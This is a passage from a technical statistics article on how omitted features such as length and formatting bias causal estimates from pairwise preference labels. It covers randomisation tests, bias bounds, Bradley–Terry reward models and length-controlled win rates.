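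The proof carries over to this case. Suppose we draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each feature of a partner, and each setting adds the feature if the number is no larger than that setting's probability. The heavy setting then adds every feature the light setting adds, so moving from light to heavy never removes a feature. With the effects above, the contrast is 0.6 × (−0.03 − 0.04 − 0.15) = −0.132. The argument requires the analyst to compare the assigned settings and the developer to add the features separately. Asking a model to "format heavily" would not work, because the model might also change the wording or the length.

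### A quality index can reverse without any dependence

Analysts often weight features rather than count them. A rubric might give a partner 3 points for a correct answer, 2 for citing a source and 2 for a clear layout. Suppose the focal response has a 0.60 chance of beating a partner with none of these features, and that this chance falls by 0.30 if the partner's answer is correct, by 0.05 if it cites a source and by 0.05 if its layout is clear.

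| Partner's score | What the partner has | Focal response's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | 0.60 |
| 2 | A source or a clear layout | 0.55 |
| 3 | A correct answer | 0.30 |
| 4 | A source and a clear layout | 0.50 |
| 5 | A correct answer and one of the other two | 0.25 |
| 7 | All three | 0.20 |

The focal response's chance of being preferred is 0.20 higher against a partner that scores 4 than against one that scores 3, even though each of the partner's three features lowers that chance. A partner scores 3 only if it is correct but has neither a source nor a clear layout, and 4 only if it has both but is not correct. Making the features independent would change how often each score occurs, but not which features produce a score of 3 or 4.

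The weights come from a counterexample by Leung, in which three units receive independent treatments. One unit's outcome is 0 under the only assignment that scores 4, and 1 under the only assignment that scores 3. The other two units' outcomes are always 0, so the average contrast between scores 4 and 3 is −1/3, although no treatment lowers any unit's outcome. His result for counts therefore does not extend to weighted sums.

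In the version with partners, the effect can be misinterpreted even when the mapping is correctly specified. Partners with the same score always leave the focal response with the same chance of being preferred, so the index is a correctly specified mapping. The true causal effect of replacing a partner that scores 3 with one that scores 4 is therefore 0.20, but it would be a mistake to call this the effect of a better partner.

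If the rubric had given 6 points for a correct answer and 1 for each of the other features, in proportion to their effects, a higher score would always have meant a lower chance of the focal response being preferred. But an analyst who already knew the effects would have little need for the index. It is more practical to list which combinations of features produce each score, and to compare two scores only when the higher one always comes from adding features to the combination behind the lower one. Here, the analyst could compare 5 with 3, 4 with 2, and any score with 0 or 7.

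### The dispute over what a sign should preserve

Sävje (2024), in *Rejoinder*, replied to an earlier version of Leung's results with his own criterion for sign preservation. As Leung restates it, a contrast preserves signs if it is never negative when every outcome possible under exposure a is at least as high as every outcome possible under exposure b, and never positive when the reverse holds. Sävje proved that random assignment is enough to satisfy this criterion for any exposure mapping, with no assumption about interference.

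The proof uses the same idea as the table of random picks. The difference between two averages equals the average difference over all pairs of an outcome under a and an outcome under b. If none of those differences is negative, their average can't be negative.

Leung accepts the proof but objects that the criterion is too easy for the contrast to satisfy. The differences in the table range from −0.15 to 0.25. Because they do not all share a sign, the criterion does not restrict the contrast between long and short partners, so −0.07 satisfies it. The same happens in his two-person example, where one of the differences compares treating only the first person with treating only the second. That difference is not the effect of anyone's own treatment, but including it is enough to leave the contrast unrestricted.

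He argues that the right criterion depends on which effects the researcher wants to learn about. For a single treatment, the relevant differences hold everyone else's treatment fixed. For a count, they only add treatments, and for a group of recorded treatments, they hold the omitted ones fixed. His theorems need further conditions because a contrast can fail these stricter criteria.

Leung's argument is stronger if the analyst wants to make a claim about length itself. But Sävje's criterion can still guarantee a sign, as it does for the contrast between formatted and plain partners in the invented example. The focal response's chance of being preferred is at most 0.35 against any formatted partner and at least 0.50 against any plain one, so the contrast must be negative. This is also the case in which the recorded effects outweigh the omitted ones. Any difference between an outcome under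 a and an outcome under b is a recorded effect plus a change due to omitted features. If all the recorded effects have the same sign and are larger in magnitude than any such change, every difference has that sign too. Leung's result for dominant effects therefore follows from Sävje's criterion.

The −0.07 is the total effect of the partner's length only if lengthening a response causes the whole difference in formatting between long and short responses, and the pool does not show whether it does. If asking the partner's model for a longer answer raises its chance of formatting that answer from 20% to 80%, the request lowers the focal response's chance of being preferred by 0.07. But the same pool could come from two models, one that writes long answers and usually formats them and another that writes short answers and usually doesn't. If each model kept its formatting habits when asked for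 more length, the request would raise the focal response's chance by 0.05. Leung considers total effects of this type, which include any change that one treatment causes in the others, and doubts that contrasts can reveal them without extremely restrictive assumptions.

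## Testing the mapping and bounding the remaining error

Finished responses can show that long partners are harder to beat, but not whether raters react to the length or to the formatting that comes with it. A developer can learn more by changing a feature of the partner that the mapping omits, holding fixed everything the mapping records, and checking whether raters choose differently. If they do, the mapping is misspecified. If they don't, the result covers only the feature that changed, and the developer still needs to bound the error that other features could cause.

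Most of the methods below come from research on people in networks, so their versions for response pairs are derivations.

### A test for one omitted feature

Suppose the analyst records only whether the partner is long, and suspects that raters also react to formatting. The test has four steps:

1. Fix a prompt, a focal response and a long partner.
2. Prepare a plain version and a heavily formatted version of the partner, both of them long.
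3. Toss a coin for each comparison to decide which version the rater sees, and use a new rater each time.
4. Compare the focal response's share of wins against the two versions.

If nothing but the partner's length mattered, the two shares would differ only by chance. In the invented example, a focal response without a source has a 0.55 chance against a long, plain partner and a 0.35 chance against a long, formatted one. To detect a difference between two chances p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, in a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

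7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent comparisons. The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the normal-distribution values for the 5% level and for 80% power.

| What the mapping omits | Chances to tell apart | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.55 and 0.35 | about 94 |
| Length | 0.55 and 0.50 | about 1,560 |
| A feature that matters very little | 0.55 and 0.53 | about 9,700 |

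The second row is for an analyst who records formatting but not length, and therefore compares long, plain partners with short, plain ones. Testing for a strong omitted feature takes little data, but the amount needed rises with the inverse square of the effect.

### Basing the p-value on the coin tosses

These sample sizes assume independent comparisons, but labels that share a rater or a model version are often dependent. A randomisation test, which goes back to R. A. Fisher, doesn't need this assumption because it relies only on the coin tosses.

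Suppose that in eight comparisons with a long partner, a separate coin toss decides whether each partner is plain or formatted. Four turn out plain and four formatted, and the focal response beats all the plain ones and loses to all the formatted ones. If formatting made no difference, the eight labels would have been the same however the coins had landed. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight partners are plain, and only two of them produce a gap this large, one in each direction. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

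With more comparisons, there are too many possible divisions to list, so the analyst redraws the formatting at random thousands of times and estimates the p-value as the share of redraws in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) shows that the variance of this estimate is at most 1/(4B) for B redraws, so with 10,000 redraws its standard deviation is at most 0.005.

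Fisher's method requires a sharp hypothesis, meaning one that lets the analyst work out every outcome under every assignment from the outcomes under one assignment. The hypothesis that nothing about the partner matters is sharp, but the hypothesis that only the partner's length matters isn't, because the analyst can't infer from a label against a long partner what the label against a short one would have been. Athey and colleagues get around this with what they call an artificial experiment. They select a set of focal units and consider only the assignments that leave those units' exposures unchanged. The hypothesis becomes sharp within that set because it implies that each focal unit's outcome stays the same. The redraws in the example do this by moving formatting between long partners without making any partner short.

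When people are in pairs, Athey and colleagues choose one focal person from each pair. If both were focal, the analyst could not vary either person's treatment, and if neither were, the analyst would not use the pair's outcomes. Choosing one person means ignoring the other's outcome, but under forced choice the partner's label adds no information.

*Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (Basse, Feller and Toulis, 2017) considers hypotheses about particular exposures. In most settings with interference, these hypotheses are not sharp because they cover only some of the possible exposures. One example is the hypothesis that long, plain partners have the same effect as long, formatted ones. The analyst can test it by excluding all comparisons with short partners.

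The p-value is still valid when raters sometimes change their minds or supply many labels each. If formatting has no influence on any choice, the labels are unrelated to the coin tosses, however strongly they are related to each other. But the redraws must assign formatting the same way the developer did. If the developer formatted five of ten whole batches, each redraw must also choose five whole batches, and there are only 252 ways to do that. If a single toss decided the formatting of every partner, there is nothing to redraw within the data, so no test is possible.

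### Testing a mapping on existing comparisons

A developer who has drawn partners at random from a stored pool can test the mapping without collecting new labels. Hoshino and Yanagi (2023), in *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure*, test a mapping by comparing it with a finer one. Here, the mapping under test records the partner's length, and the finer one records both length and formatting.

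For each comparison, the analyst redraws the partner from the stored responses to the same prompt that have the actual partner's recorded length, using the original probabilities. The analyst keeps the label fixed because, under the hypothesis, the redraw would not change it. The analyst then recalculates the gap between the focal response's win shares against formatted and plain partners, and repeats the process many times.

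A rejection shows that length alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that formatting is responsible, because formatted responses in the pool may also be more accurate or more confident. The four-step test can attribute the difference to formatting only if the two versions of the partner are otherwise the same.

Hoshino and Yanagi prove that the test keeps its false-rejection rate with any finer mapping, but the choice of mapping strongly affects its power. They give the example of a poor mapping that adds only one particular person's treatment, so the test can detect only that person's influence on others. Adding "partner contains a table" would cause the same problem if few partners contain one. The test also can't detect influences that the redraws hold fixed. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that tests of this kind detect only effects of non-focal units on focal ones. For example,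 redrawing partners will not reveal whether a rater is still thinking about the focal response from an earlier pair.

Effects can also cancel out when the test only compares overall win shares. Suppose formatting the partner lowers the focal response's chance of winning by 0.20 on coding prompts but raises it by 0.20 on small talk. With equal numbers of both, the overall gap is zero even though the mapping is wrong on every prompt. Adding up the squared gaps within each type of prompt would reveal the effect.

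Ham, Imai and Janson (2024) offer a more flexible test in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*. They test whether an attribute matters in any way, given all the others, by redrawing that attribute and leaving the rest unchanged. The test statistic can come from a machine-learning model, which may find an interaction the analyst did not think of. The p-value remains valid as long as the analyst repeats the entire calculation, including the model fitting, for every redraw. This method needs the least adaptation because conjoint profiles come in pairs, although their attributes are much easier to redraw than the style of a text.

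#### Several candidate mappings

*Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (Tiwari and Basu, 2026) tests the residual left after subtracting the part of the outcome that the exposure predicts. If the mapping is right, this residual should be unrelated to the treatments. The residuals are estimates, so the test is valid only in large samples, whereas redrawing partners of the same length gives an exact test. But the residual test could help when the mapping records length as an exact word count, because few stored responses to a prompt have the same number of words.

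They also warn that testing several mappings increases the risk of rejecting a correct one. An analyst with five candidates could divide the 5% level by five and test each at 1%. Separating 0.55 from 0.35 would then take a sample of about 139 per group instead of 94. The correction is unnecessary if each mapping adds detail to the one before. The analyst can start with the coarsest mapping, test each at 5%, and stop at the first one not rejected. If one mapping is correct, all the finer ones are too. A false rejection can therefore occur only if the test rejects the coarsest correct mapping, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

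### What a failure to reject leaves open

The mapping at which the analyst stops may still be wrong, because the test may have been too small to detect the error. With 94 comparisons per group and win shares near one half, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 0.14 on either side, so an observed gap of zero is compatible with a fairly large effect. With 1,560 per group, the interval extends about 0.035 on either side. Analysts should report this interval as well as the p-value. They should also name the features they did not vary, since a test of formatting provides no evidence about tone.

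*On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* shows that, for any test of one exposure mapping against a finer one, the worst-case rate of rejecting a correct mapping and the worst-case rate of failing to reject a wrong one sum to at least one. In the worst case, no test does better than rejecting at random without looking at the data. The bound holds for every sample size, even when the mapping is as wrong as it can be, so more data cannot solve the problem in general.

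The proof uses two situations that produce labels with the same distribution, so no statistic can tell them apart. Adapted to pairs, the first is a situation in which the partner's formatting has no effect. Half of the raters would choose the focal response against either version of the partner, and the other half would never choose it. In the second, formatting determines every rater's choice. Half of the raters would choose the focal response only if the partner is plain, and the other half only if it is formatted. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random, so in both situations the focal response wins about half of the comparisons against each version.

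The theorem is not a problem for preference labels when the outcome is the focal response's chance of being chosen, averaged over raters, because both situations then have the same outcome of 0.50 and there is no error to detect. A developer can estimate that average for a given prompt by showing the same two versions to many randomly chosen raters. The theorem does matter for claims about each rater, or about each prompt when there is only one label per prompt.

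In those cases, the analyst has to rule out some patterns of effects in advance. In the impossibility paper's example, assuming that effects are proportional to the share of treated neighbours makes a reliable test possible. That assumption doesn't help for a pair with one yes-or-no omitted feature, since a straight line fits any two values. It is more useful to assume that formatting the partner never helps the focal response, whatever the prompt and rater. Effects then can't cancel, so an average effect of zero means there is no effect anywhere. But this assumption has to come from outside the test, and a single rater who dislikes headings would violate it.

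Hoshino and Yanagi applied their test to experiments on farmers' insurance and on conflict in schools. They concluded that having at least one treated peer "may serve as a good summary statistic". Their caution is appropriate because failing to reject a mapping supports it only against alternatives the test could have detected.

### Editing one feature of a text

The four-step test needs two versions of the same partner, but it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. A script can remove bold type without changing any words. But turning a bulleted list into paragraphs requires new sentences, and a language model asked to do it may also correct mistakes, shorten the text or make it sound more confident.

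These side effects are mostly harmless when the goal is to reject the length-only mapping. If both versions are long and raters treat them differently, length alone is not enough, whatever caused the difference. The side effects matter when the analyst needs to know the size of the formatting effect, as the bounds below require.

Reber and colleagues (2024) propose a correction in *RATE*, a method for measuring how features of a response affect a reward model's score. They rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites, instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. The same approach could work with human raters. If any rewriting polishes the partner and so lowers the focal response's chance of being preferred by 0.04, the drop would occur with both rewrites, and comparing them would cancel it.

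| Partner | Focal response's chance |
|---|---|
| Original, long and plain | 0.55 |
| First rewrite, long and formatted | 0.31 |
| Second rewrite, long and plain again | 0.51 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of −0.24, which combines formatting with polish. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure, −0.20, because both have the polish. If the original had been formatted, with a chance of 0.35, comparing it with its plain rewrite at 0.51 would have given −0.16. The error in the single-rewrite comparison therefore changes direction depending on whether the original is formatted, so the developer can detect it simply by comparing results from both kinds of original.

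The correction works only if the side effects are the same in both rewrites. If the second rewrite added another 0.04 of polish, the chance in the last row would be 0.47 and the estimate would be −0.16. Side effects that depend on the formatting don't cancel either. If the model sounds more confident whenever it uses headings, both comparisons include the effect of confidence. Developers should check the rewrites for changes in length and accuracy, and have people check the tone of a sample.

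A second rewrite back to the original style would also provide the neutral paraphrase that the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues lacked.

### How much an omitted feature can shift the estimate

An analyst who presents −0.07 as an expected exposure effect, as Sävje recommends, has no misspecification bias to correct. Xu and Forastiere instead want the effect of changing the exposure under the true interference mechanism, and treat any departure from it as bias. A developer who wants to know what raters think of length needs to take this second view.

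Here, the bias is the effect of formatting times the difference in how common it is among long and short partners. If the effect is at most G in either direction, and the difference is at most D, the bias can't exceed GD. The effect of length is then within

−0.07 ± GD.

| Largest effect of formatting, G | Range if D = 0.20 | Range if D = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.08 to −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
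| 0.10 | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| 0.20 | −0.11 to −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.05 |

In the invented example, G = 0.20 and D = 0.60, and the true effect of 0.05 is at the very end of the range. The sign of the estimate is secure only if GD is below 0.07, which requires G to be below about 0.12 when D = 0.60.

Knowing the direction of the bias narrows the range. If the analyst is confident that formatting the partner never helps the focal response, and that long partners are formatted at least as often as short ones, the bias can only be negative. The effect of length is then between −0.07 and 0.05.

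D is usually easier to obtain than G, because a script can count headings in the pool. G can come from the four-step test, but the analyst should use the end of the confidence interval farther from zero instead of the estimate. If the test had only 94 comparisons per group and found an effect of −0.20, the interval would extend to about −0.34. With G = 0.34, the effect of length could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.13. With 1,560 comparisons per group and the same estimate, G would be about 0.23 and the range would be −0.21 to 0.07.

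The developer's choice of which partners to edit also determines which effect the range applies to. If G comes from adding and removing formatting on long partners, the range applies to the effect of lengthening the short partners in the pool. If G comes from editing short partners, the range applies to the effect of shortening the long ones. The two are the same in the example, where formatting matters equally at both lengths.

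Sampling error in the contrast widens the range further. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin for sampling error is about 0.061, so the sign is secure only if GD is below 0.009. With 10,000 comparisons, GD must be below about 0.05. A larger dataset therefore leaves more room for error from omitted features, but the limit on GD never rises above 0.07.

When the mapping omits several features whose effects don't interact, the analyst can add up the GD for each. Suppose long partners also sound confident 30 percentage points more often, and a confident tone changes the focal response's chance of being preferred by at most 0.10. The total bias is then at most 0.12 + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.15.

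When omitted features interact, treating every combination of them as a separate kind of partner is safer. G is then the largest difference in the focal response's chance of being preferred between any two kinds of the same length. D is the largest difference, across all groups of kinds, between the share of long partners and the share of short partners that fall into the group. This version covers unmeasured features only if the analyst can defend a value of G for them. If the omitted features include accuracy, G may be so large that the range is almost uninformative.

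### Bounds from a sensitivity model

*Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* proposes a more general way to calculate bounds. The framework assumes that the researcher knows the network and has measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome, that every exposure can occur, and that some correct mapping exists. The researcher then specifies how far the assumed mapping g can be from the correct mapping g*, using two numbers b⁻ and b⁺ such that

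b⁻ ≤ P(g* = z) / P(g = z) ≤ b⁺

for each exposure z and each set of background characteristics. If both numbers are 1, the bounds shrink to a single value. As b⁻ falls to 0 and b⁺ grows without limit, they widen to the full range of the outcome.

The general formula simplifies for labels of 0 and 1. If the focal response wins a share p of its comparisons at a given exposure, its chance of winning under the correct mapping is at least the larger of p/b⁺ and 1 − (1 − p)/b⁻, and at most the smaller of p/b⁻ and 1 − (1 − p)/b⁺.

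The framework covers three kinds of error: using a simple average of neighbours' treatments when the correct average is weighted, putting a threshold in the wrong place, and missing effects from beyond the immediate neighbours. The threshold error has the clearest counterpart in pairs. Suppose raters care only about whether the partner is long. The analyst puts the cutoff at 400 words, which half of the partners exceed, but the raters' cutoff could be anywhere from 350 words, which 55% exceed, to 450 words, which 45% exceed. The ratios then lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the win share is 39% against long partners and 46% against short ones, the bounds are 0.355 to 0.433 for long partners and 0.418 to 0.509 for short ones. The difference between the two gives an effect between about −0.15 and 0.02, so even this small uncertainty about the cutoff makes the sign uncertain.

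Random assignment allows a much narrower range here. If the true cutoff is 450 words, a tenth of the partners recorded as long are really short. The focal response's chance q against truly long partners then satisfies 0.39 = 0.9q + 0.1 × 0.46, so q = 0.382 and the effect is −0.078. A cutoff of 350 words gives the same effect, and cutoffs in between give effects between −0.078 and −0.07. The general bounds are wider because they don't use the assumption that all truly long partners are alike.

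The framework is much less suitable when the mapping omits style. Suppose raters care only about formatting, and the focal response wins with probability 0.50 against plain partners and 0.30 against formatted ones. Half of the partners in the invented pool are long, and half are formatted. "Partner is long" and the correct mapping, "partner is formatted", therefore have the same probabilities, and both ratios are 1. The bounds would shrink to 0.34, the focal response's share of wins against long partners, although the correct value is 0.30. Comparing overall frequencies does not show that the two mappings pick out different partners. An analyst would need a limit on how much the mappings disagree for each kind of partner, and the product GD uses the same information more simply.

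In experiments on synthetic networks of 1,000 and 6,000 units, the framework's bounds contained the true effect when the allowed error was at least as large as the actual error. When the researchers allowed only half of the actual error, the bounds missed part of the effect. For direct effects with spillovers from beyond the immediate neighbours, the intervals covered 8.71% of the outcome's range on average and always excluded zero. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the size of the misspecification because they had created it. An analyst of preference labels has to supply b⁻ and b⁺ from experience or a separate experiment.

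### When the analyst isn't sure which text matters

Weinstein and Nevo study a different error, in which the mapping's formula is right but the network is wrong. They show that the bias in an average outcome is at most 2κ times the average probability that a unit with a given recorded exposure has a different true exposure, where κ is the largest absolute value of an outcome. Preference labels coded 0 or 1 differ by at most 1, so their bias is at most this average probability.

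One natural application is a ranking of four responses that an engineer has split into pairs. Suppose raters judge each response against its closest rival instead of the recorded partner. If that rival is short in 10% of the comparisons where the recorded partner is long, the estimated chance that a response beats a long rival is wrong by at most 0.10.

Researchers who have several candidate networks can use Weinstein and Nevo's robust estimator. It keeps only the units whose exposure is the same under every candidate, and weights each by the inverse of the probability that all the candidates give it that exposure. If any candidate is correct, every remaining unit has the right exposure, so the estimate is unbiased even if researchers don't know which one it is. The sample is smaller, however, because the estimator drops the other units. In Weinstein and Nevo's simulations, the bias almost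 disappeared whenever the true network was among the candidates, and the standard deviation grew with the number of candidates.

Weinstein and Nevo also applied the estimator to 2,983 students in 56 schools, half of which had joined an anti-conflict programme. They used four networks, based on students' lists of their best friends or of the people they spent time with, before and after the programme. For students without participating friends, the estimated effect of taking part on wearing a wristband in support of the programme was between 0.25 and 0.27 with each network separately and 0.23 with all four together, using Hájek weights. They conclude that the result is robust to the choice of network, but all of these estimates are less than two standard errors from zero, so the data don't firmly establish an effect.

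The proof also applies to pairs and to uncertainty about the mapping's formula. An analyst who doesn't know whether "long" begins at 300, 400 or 500 words could keep only partners with fewer than 300 words or more than 500. If one of the three cutoffs is right, the resulting estimate is unbiased.

The estimator does not help if every candidate mapping is wrong. An analyst who isn't sure whether length or formatting matters might keep only the partners on which the two mappings agree. This leaves long, formatted partners and short, plain ones, and in the invented example their contrast of −0.15 is the joint effect of both features.

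#### Simulating the possible errors

Weinstein and Nevo propose a probabilistic bias analysis for researchers with only one network. The researchers describe the likely errors with a probability distribution, draw a possible true network from it, recalculate the effect, and repeat this many times. They can also add a random draw each time to account for ordinary sampling error. The spread of the results shows how much the suspected errors could matter.

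In a trial of mental health lessons with 895 students in 24 classes at two Kenyan schools, students from different classes may have talked to each other. Allowing for such contact barely changed the average estimate, but the intervals widened once they included both the contact between classes and sampling error.

An analyst of response pairs can simulate the effect of an omitted feature in the same way. Suppose formatting is 60 percentage points more common among long partners, and the analyst believes it lowers the focal response's chance of being preferred by an amount g, equally likely to be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. Each draw of g gives a corrected length effect of −0.07 + 0.60g. The results are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.11, and 92% are positive. Adding the sampling error from 1,000 comparisons widens the range, so that the central 95% of results fall between −0.04 and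 0.14, and 85% of all results are positive.

This is more informative than the range of −0.19 to 0.05, but only because the analyst has assumed more. The data do not update the distribution of g, so the 85% depends on the analyst's choice of distribution as well as the data. If the analyst had instead believed that g was between 0 and 0.20, only 42% of the corrected effects would have been positive before adding sampling error. Weinstein and Nevo therefore recommend repeating the analysis with different distributions. A developer can narrow the choice of distribution by measuring the effect of formatting in an editing experiment.

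## Reward models that reduce the partner to one score

In the examples so far, an analyst chose how to summarise the partner, for instance by its length. A reward model learns its own summary, the score r(x, y) that it gives response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into a chance of winning:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

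Developers fit the scores by minimising the loss

−Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other one. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, and 1.31 if it puts that response 1 point behind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of these chances. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

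### Bradley–Terry as an exposure mapping

The Bradley–Terry model implies an exposure mapping in which the exposure is the partner's score, although the literature on interference does not describe it that way. For a fixed prompt and focal response, the partner's text enters the formula only through r(x, y′). Any two partners with the same score therefore leave the focal response with the same chance of winning, as correct specification requires.

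For a single focal response, this assumes nothing. Whatever its chances against each partner, we could choose partner scores that reproduce them. The assumption has content because each partner must keep the same score against every focal response. In terms of log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the model is

log-odds that y beats y′ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Editing the focal response changes only r(x, y), so the edit must shift the log-odds by the same amount against every partner. The effect in percentage points can still vary by partner.

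The invented example from earlier breaks this rule. Citing a source raises the focal response's chance of being preferred from 0.50 to 0.62 against a short, plain partner, which adds 0.49 to the log-odds. Against a short, formatted partner, the chance rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, which adds 0.09. A single score per response cannot express this difference, because under the Bradley–Terry model citing a source would add the same 0.49 against both partners and raise 0.30 to 0.41.

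### Cycles and other violations

For any three responses A, B and C, the model also requires the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A to sum to zero. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 84% of the time. A rate of 75% would violate the model, even though the responses would still clearly rank in the order A, B, C.

A cycle is a more serious violation. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, notes that cycles can arise systematically when different aspects of the same objects prevail in different comparisons. Suppose a rater compares three responses. A ranks first for accuracy, second for clarity and third for brevity. B ranks second for accuracy, third for clarity and first for brevity. C ranks third for accuracy, first for clarity and second for brevity. A rater who picks whichever response is better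 on two of the three aspects will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Disagreement between raters can also produce a cycle, even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time.

A developer can check the sum of the log-odds. If the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference were spread evenly over 16 kinds of response, as in the earlier calculation, each pair of different kinds would have about 316 comparisons. The sum for three kinds with fairly even chances would have a standard error of about 0.2. In a cycle of three 70% chances, the sum is 2.5, which would be easy to detect. A small departure from zero would be harder to interpret, because averaging over different texts within a kind can cause one even if the Bradley–Terry model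 holds for each text.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, suggest another check, which is whether the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if this holds, and they advise suspicion when, for example, the winner is an edited version of the loser. But independence is sufficient, not necessary. Even if a developer draws two responses independently and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the winner and loser are dependent unless all scores are equal, because the raters decide which is which by comparing them. Rejecting independence is therefore weak evidence against the model.

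### A ranking that comes from the sampling

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. To find the fitted scores, we set the derivative of the loss to zero for each response. With plenty of data, this gives

Σ n(A, j) × [σ(r_A − r_j) − p(A, j)] = 0

for A, and likewise for B and C. The sum runs over A's partners j, n(A, j) is the number of times A meets j, and p(A, j) is A's true chance of beating j. In words, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, given the partners it met.

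If each pair is sampled equally often, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one partner and 30% with the other, or half overall. A reward model that gives every response the same score also predicts that each wins half of its comparisons overall.

Now suppose the developer samples A–B pairs twice as often as the others. C still meets A and B equally often, so its equation is σ(r_C − r_A) + σ(r_C − r_B) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which puts C midway between A and B. If we set C's score to 0, we can write A's score as t and B's as −t. A's equation is then 2σ(2t) + σ(t) = 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7, which gives t ≈ 0.16.

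| Pair sampled twice as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| B–C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| C–A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The raters are the same in every row, so the ranking comes entirely from the sampling. In the second row, the model gives A a 54% chance of beating C, although raters choose C over A 70% of the time. More labels would make the developer more certain of these scores without correcting them.

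Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true and fitted preference probabilities for each pair. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, one set of scores removes every mismatch, so the weights do not affect the target. Otherwise, the fit has to trade one pair's mismatch against another's according to their weights.

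They confirmed this on synthetic data by training on preferences that followed the model and on altered preferences with the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

The scores can depend on how partners are sampled even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the source example, with short partners that cite no source, suppose the developer adds a source to the short, plain focal response in half of the comparisons. If the score of a short, plain response without a source is set to 0, the version with a source scores 0.45 when 20% of partners are formatted and 0.24 when 80% are. Each score correctly summarises how the response did against the partners it happened to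 be paired with, much as an expected exposure effect does.

### Borda counts and unrecorded differences between raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda-count result mentioned earlier. When labels depend on hidden context, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, defined here as a response's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Hidden context is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

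One of their examples has three responses, here called D, E and F. Raters prefer D to E 60% of the time, D to F 60% of the time, and E to F 90% of the time. D beats both others head to head and has the highest average value to raters. But D's average win rate against the other two is 60%, while E's is 65% because of its large margin over F. The reward model therefore gives E the highest score.

The proof assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often. The winner here depends on that assumption, since the equations above put D first if D–E pairs are more than 1.5 times as common as each of the other pairs. The Borda count is the special case in which all pairs are equally common. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model is trained on most texts only once and has to generalise from similar ones, so the theorem describes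 the scores it would tend towards, not the score it will give a particular text.

Changing the weights on the pairs changes the voting rule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes fitting scores to the log-odds of all pairs with equal weight, however often each pair occurs. Equal weighting would make all three scores equal in the cyclic example, whatever the sampling. The method needs an estimate for every pair, which is feasible for a few dozen language models but not for millions of texts. Equal weighting is also a choice of partner distribution, and E would still come first under it.

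*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the loss can make the ranking agree with the majority in every pair, when such a ranking exists. This would put D first, but E is the better choice if the developer wants to win as often as possible against an equal mix of the other two.

### Length-controlled win rates

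Developers often know which feature they want to discount, usually length. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a language model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The baseline was the same model without either request.

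To correct for this, they fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a win are the sum of three terms:

- the difference in strength between the two models
- a coefficient times tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation)
- a term for how each model copes with the difficulty of the instruction

The tanh function flattens out, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted chances over all instructions is meant to give the win rate if both answers had the same length. This adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same requests, and the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

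The adjustment means something different if the judge also reacts to style and style is correlated with length. Suppose a judge ignores length but prefers formatted answers, and the baseline never formats its answers. The evaluated model wins 70% of comparisons when it formats its answer and 50% when it doesn't. Half of its answers are as long as the baseline's, and 20% of these are formatted. The other half are longer, and 80% of these are formatted.

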